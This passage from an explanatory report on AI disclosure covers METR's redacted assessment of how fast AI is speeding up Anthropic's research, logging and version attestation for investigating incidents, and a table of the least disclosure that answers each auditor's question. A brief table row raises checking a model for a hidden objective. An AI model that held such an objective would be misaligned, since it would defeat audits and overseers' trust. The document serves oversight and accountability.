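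On 5 November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment shows how much a disclosure can vary with the reader. METR mainly studied company records, but a developer could make similar arrangements for weights or activations.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

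METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The public got that conclusion, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and its stated reason for removing this evidence was that it could speed up other developers.

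METR had negotiated the right to report whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A developer gives up very little by allowing this, and readers learn that they can't check the estimate from the published evidence alone.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of a report that Anthropic published in August with the private version that METR read. Public readers learned less. Anthropic told them that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators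 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out important doubt about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

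Under this arrangement, METR saw the evidence, the public got a conclusion and a description of what was missing, and rival developers learned as little as Anthropic could manage. The weak point is that Anthropic had the final say over redactions. Under the EU's procedure for fines, a company also has to describe what it has removed, but the Commission decides whether the information can stay secret. Even expert access did not settle the question. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

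### What investigators need after an incident

An evaluator can plan an assessment like METR's for months, but investigators looking into an incident have to work with whatever evidence was kept. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time an investigation begins. In their hypothetical case of an assistant that promotes a fraudulent product, the regulator saves the harmful conversations and the version number, then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

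They call the missing safeguard **model version attestation**, a verifiable, dated record that ties an output to the model's version, its settings and the documents it could access. Without this record, a regulator who tests the current model has to assume that it behaves like the version that produced the output.

A useful record of each interaction would include:

- the complete text that the model processed, including hidden instructions and any documents the system fetched
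- the fingerprint of the weights, and the versions of the surrounding software and filters
- the settings for choosing tokens, including the starting value of the random number generator
- every call to an outside tool, with its result
- the time

The developer also has to keep the old weights. Investigators can recompute the activations from the weights and this record, so the developer doesn't have to store them. The activations between the layers of Llama 3.3 70B take up more than 300,000 times as much space as the text. The text still needs protection, since it may contain private information.

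Replaying an incident can also rule out causes. In the invented case, the firm tests whether a suspicious document in its database could have produced the bad advice. The document alone doesn't reproduce the advice, so the firm has to look for other causes. It can run this test only because it saved a copy of the database before staff added and removed documents.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and their providers to keep those logs. But the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products, as WSGR Data Advisor explains. Until then, investigators can't count on such logs. A company that buys an AI system can use its contract to require the logs, and to require the developer to preserve the relevant version as soon as someone reports serious harm.

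### The least disclosure that answers each question

The table applies once someone has turned a general worry into a question that can be answered with a test or a record. If the smallest disclosure leaves serious doubts, the recipient can ask for more.

| Who asks | Question | Least disclosure that answers it | What the recipient still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Why did the company refuse me, and what would have changed that? | The data it used about me, and a form that recalculates the decision when I change them | That the form runs the model that made the decision |
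| Affected person | What has this chatbot inferred about me? | The result of a probe, with its error rate | That the provider tested the probe properly |
| Auditor | Does the score change when only the postcode does? | Queries to a version of the model that the provider has committed to | That the public service uses the same version |
| Auditor | What could this model do without its safeguards? | Queries to a version without them, and further training on the provider's servers | That the provider has supplied its most capable version |
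| Auditor | Does the model have a hidden objective, and where did it come from? | Searches of the training data, and experiments on activations at the provider | That the data is complete and the interpretability tools are accurate |
| Authority | Did the developer follow its own safety rules? | Test logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | That the company has not hidden other records |
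| Authority | What caused this harmful answer? | The record of the interaction, and a replay on the preserved version | That nobody altered the record |
| Authority | Did one developer copy another's weights? | An independent expert's comparison of both weight files | That each company supplied the real file |
| Public | Has anyone independent checked this model? | The auditor's conclusion, the level of access, and a description of any redactions | The auditor's judgement and independence |
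| Public | Did the model I chose write this reply? | A proof tied to a published commitment | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
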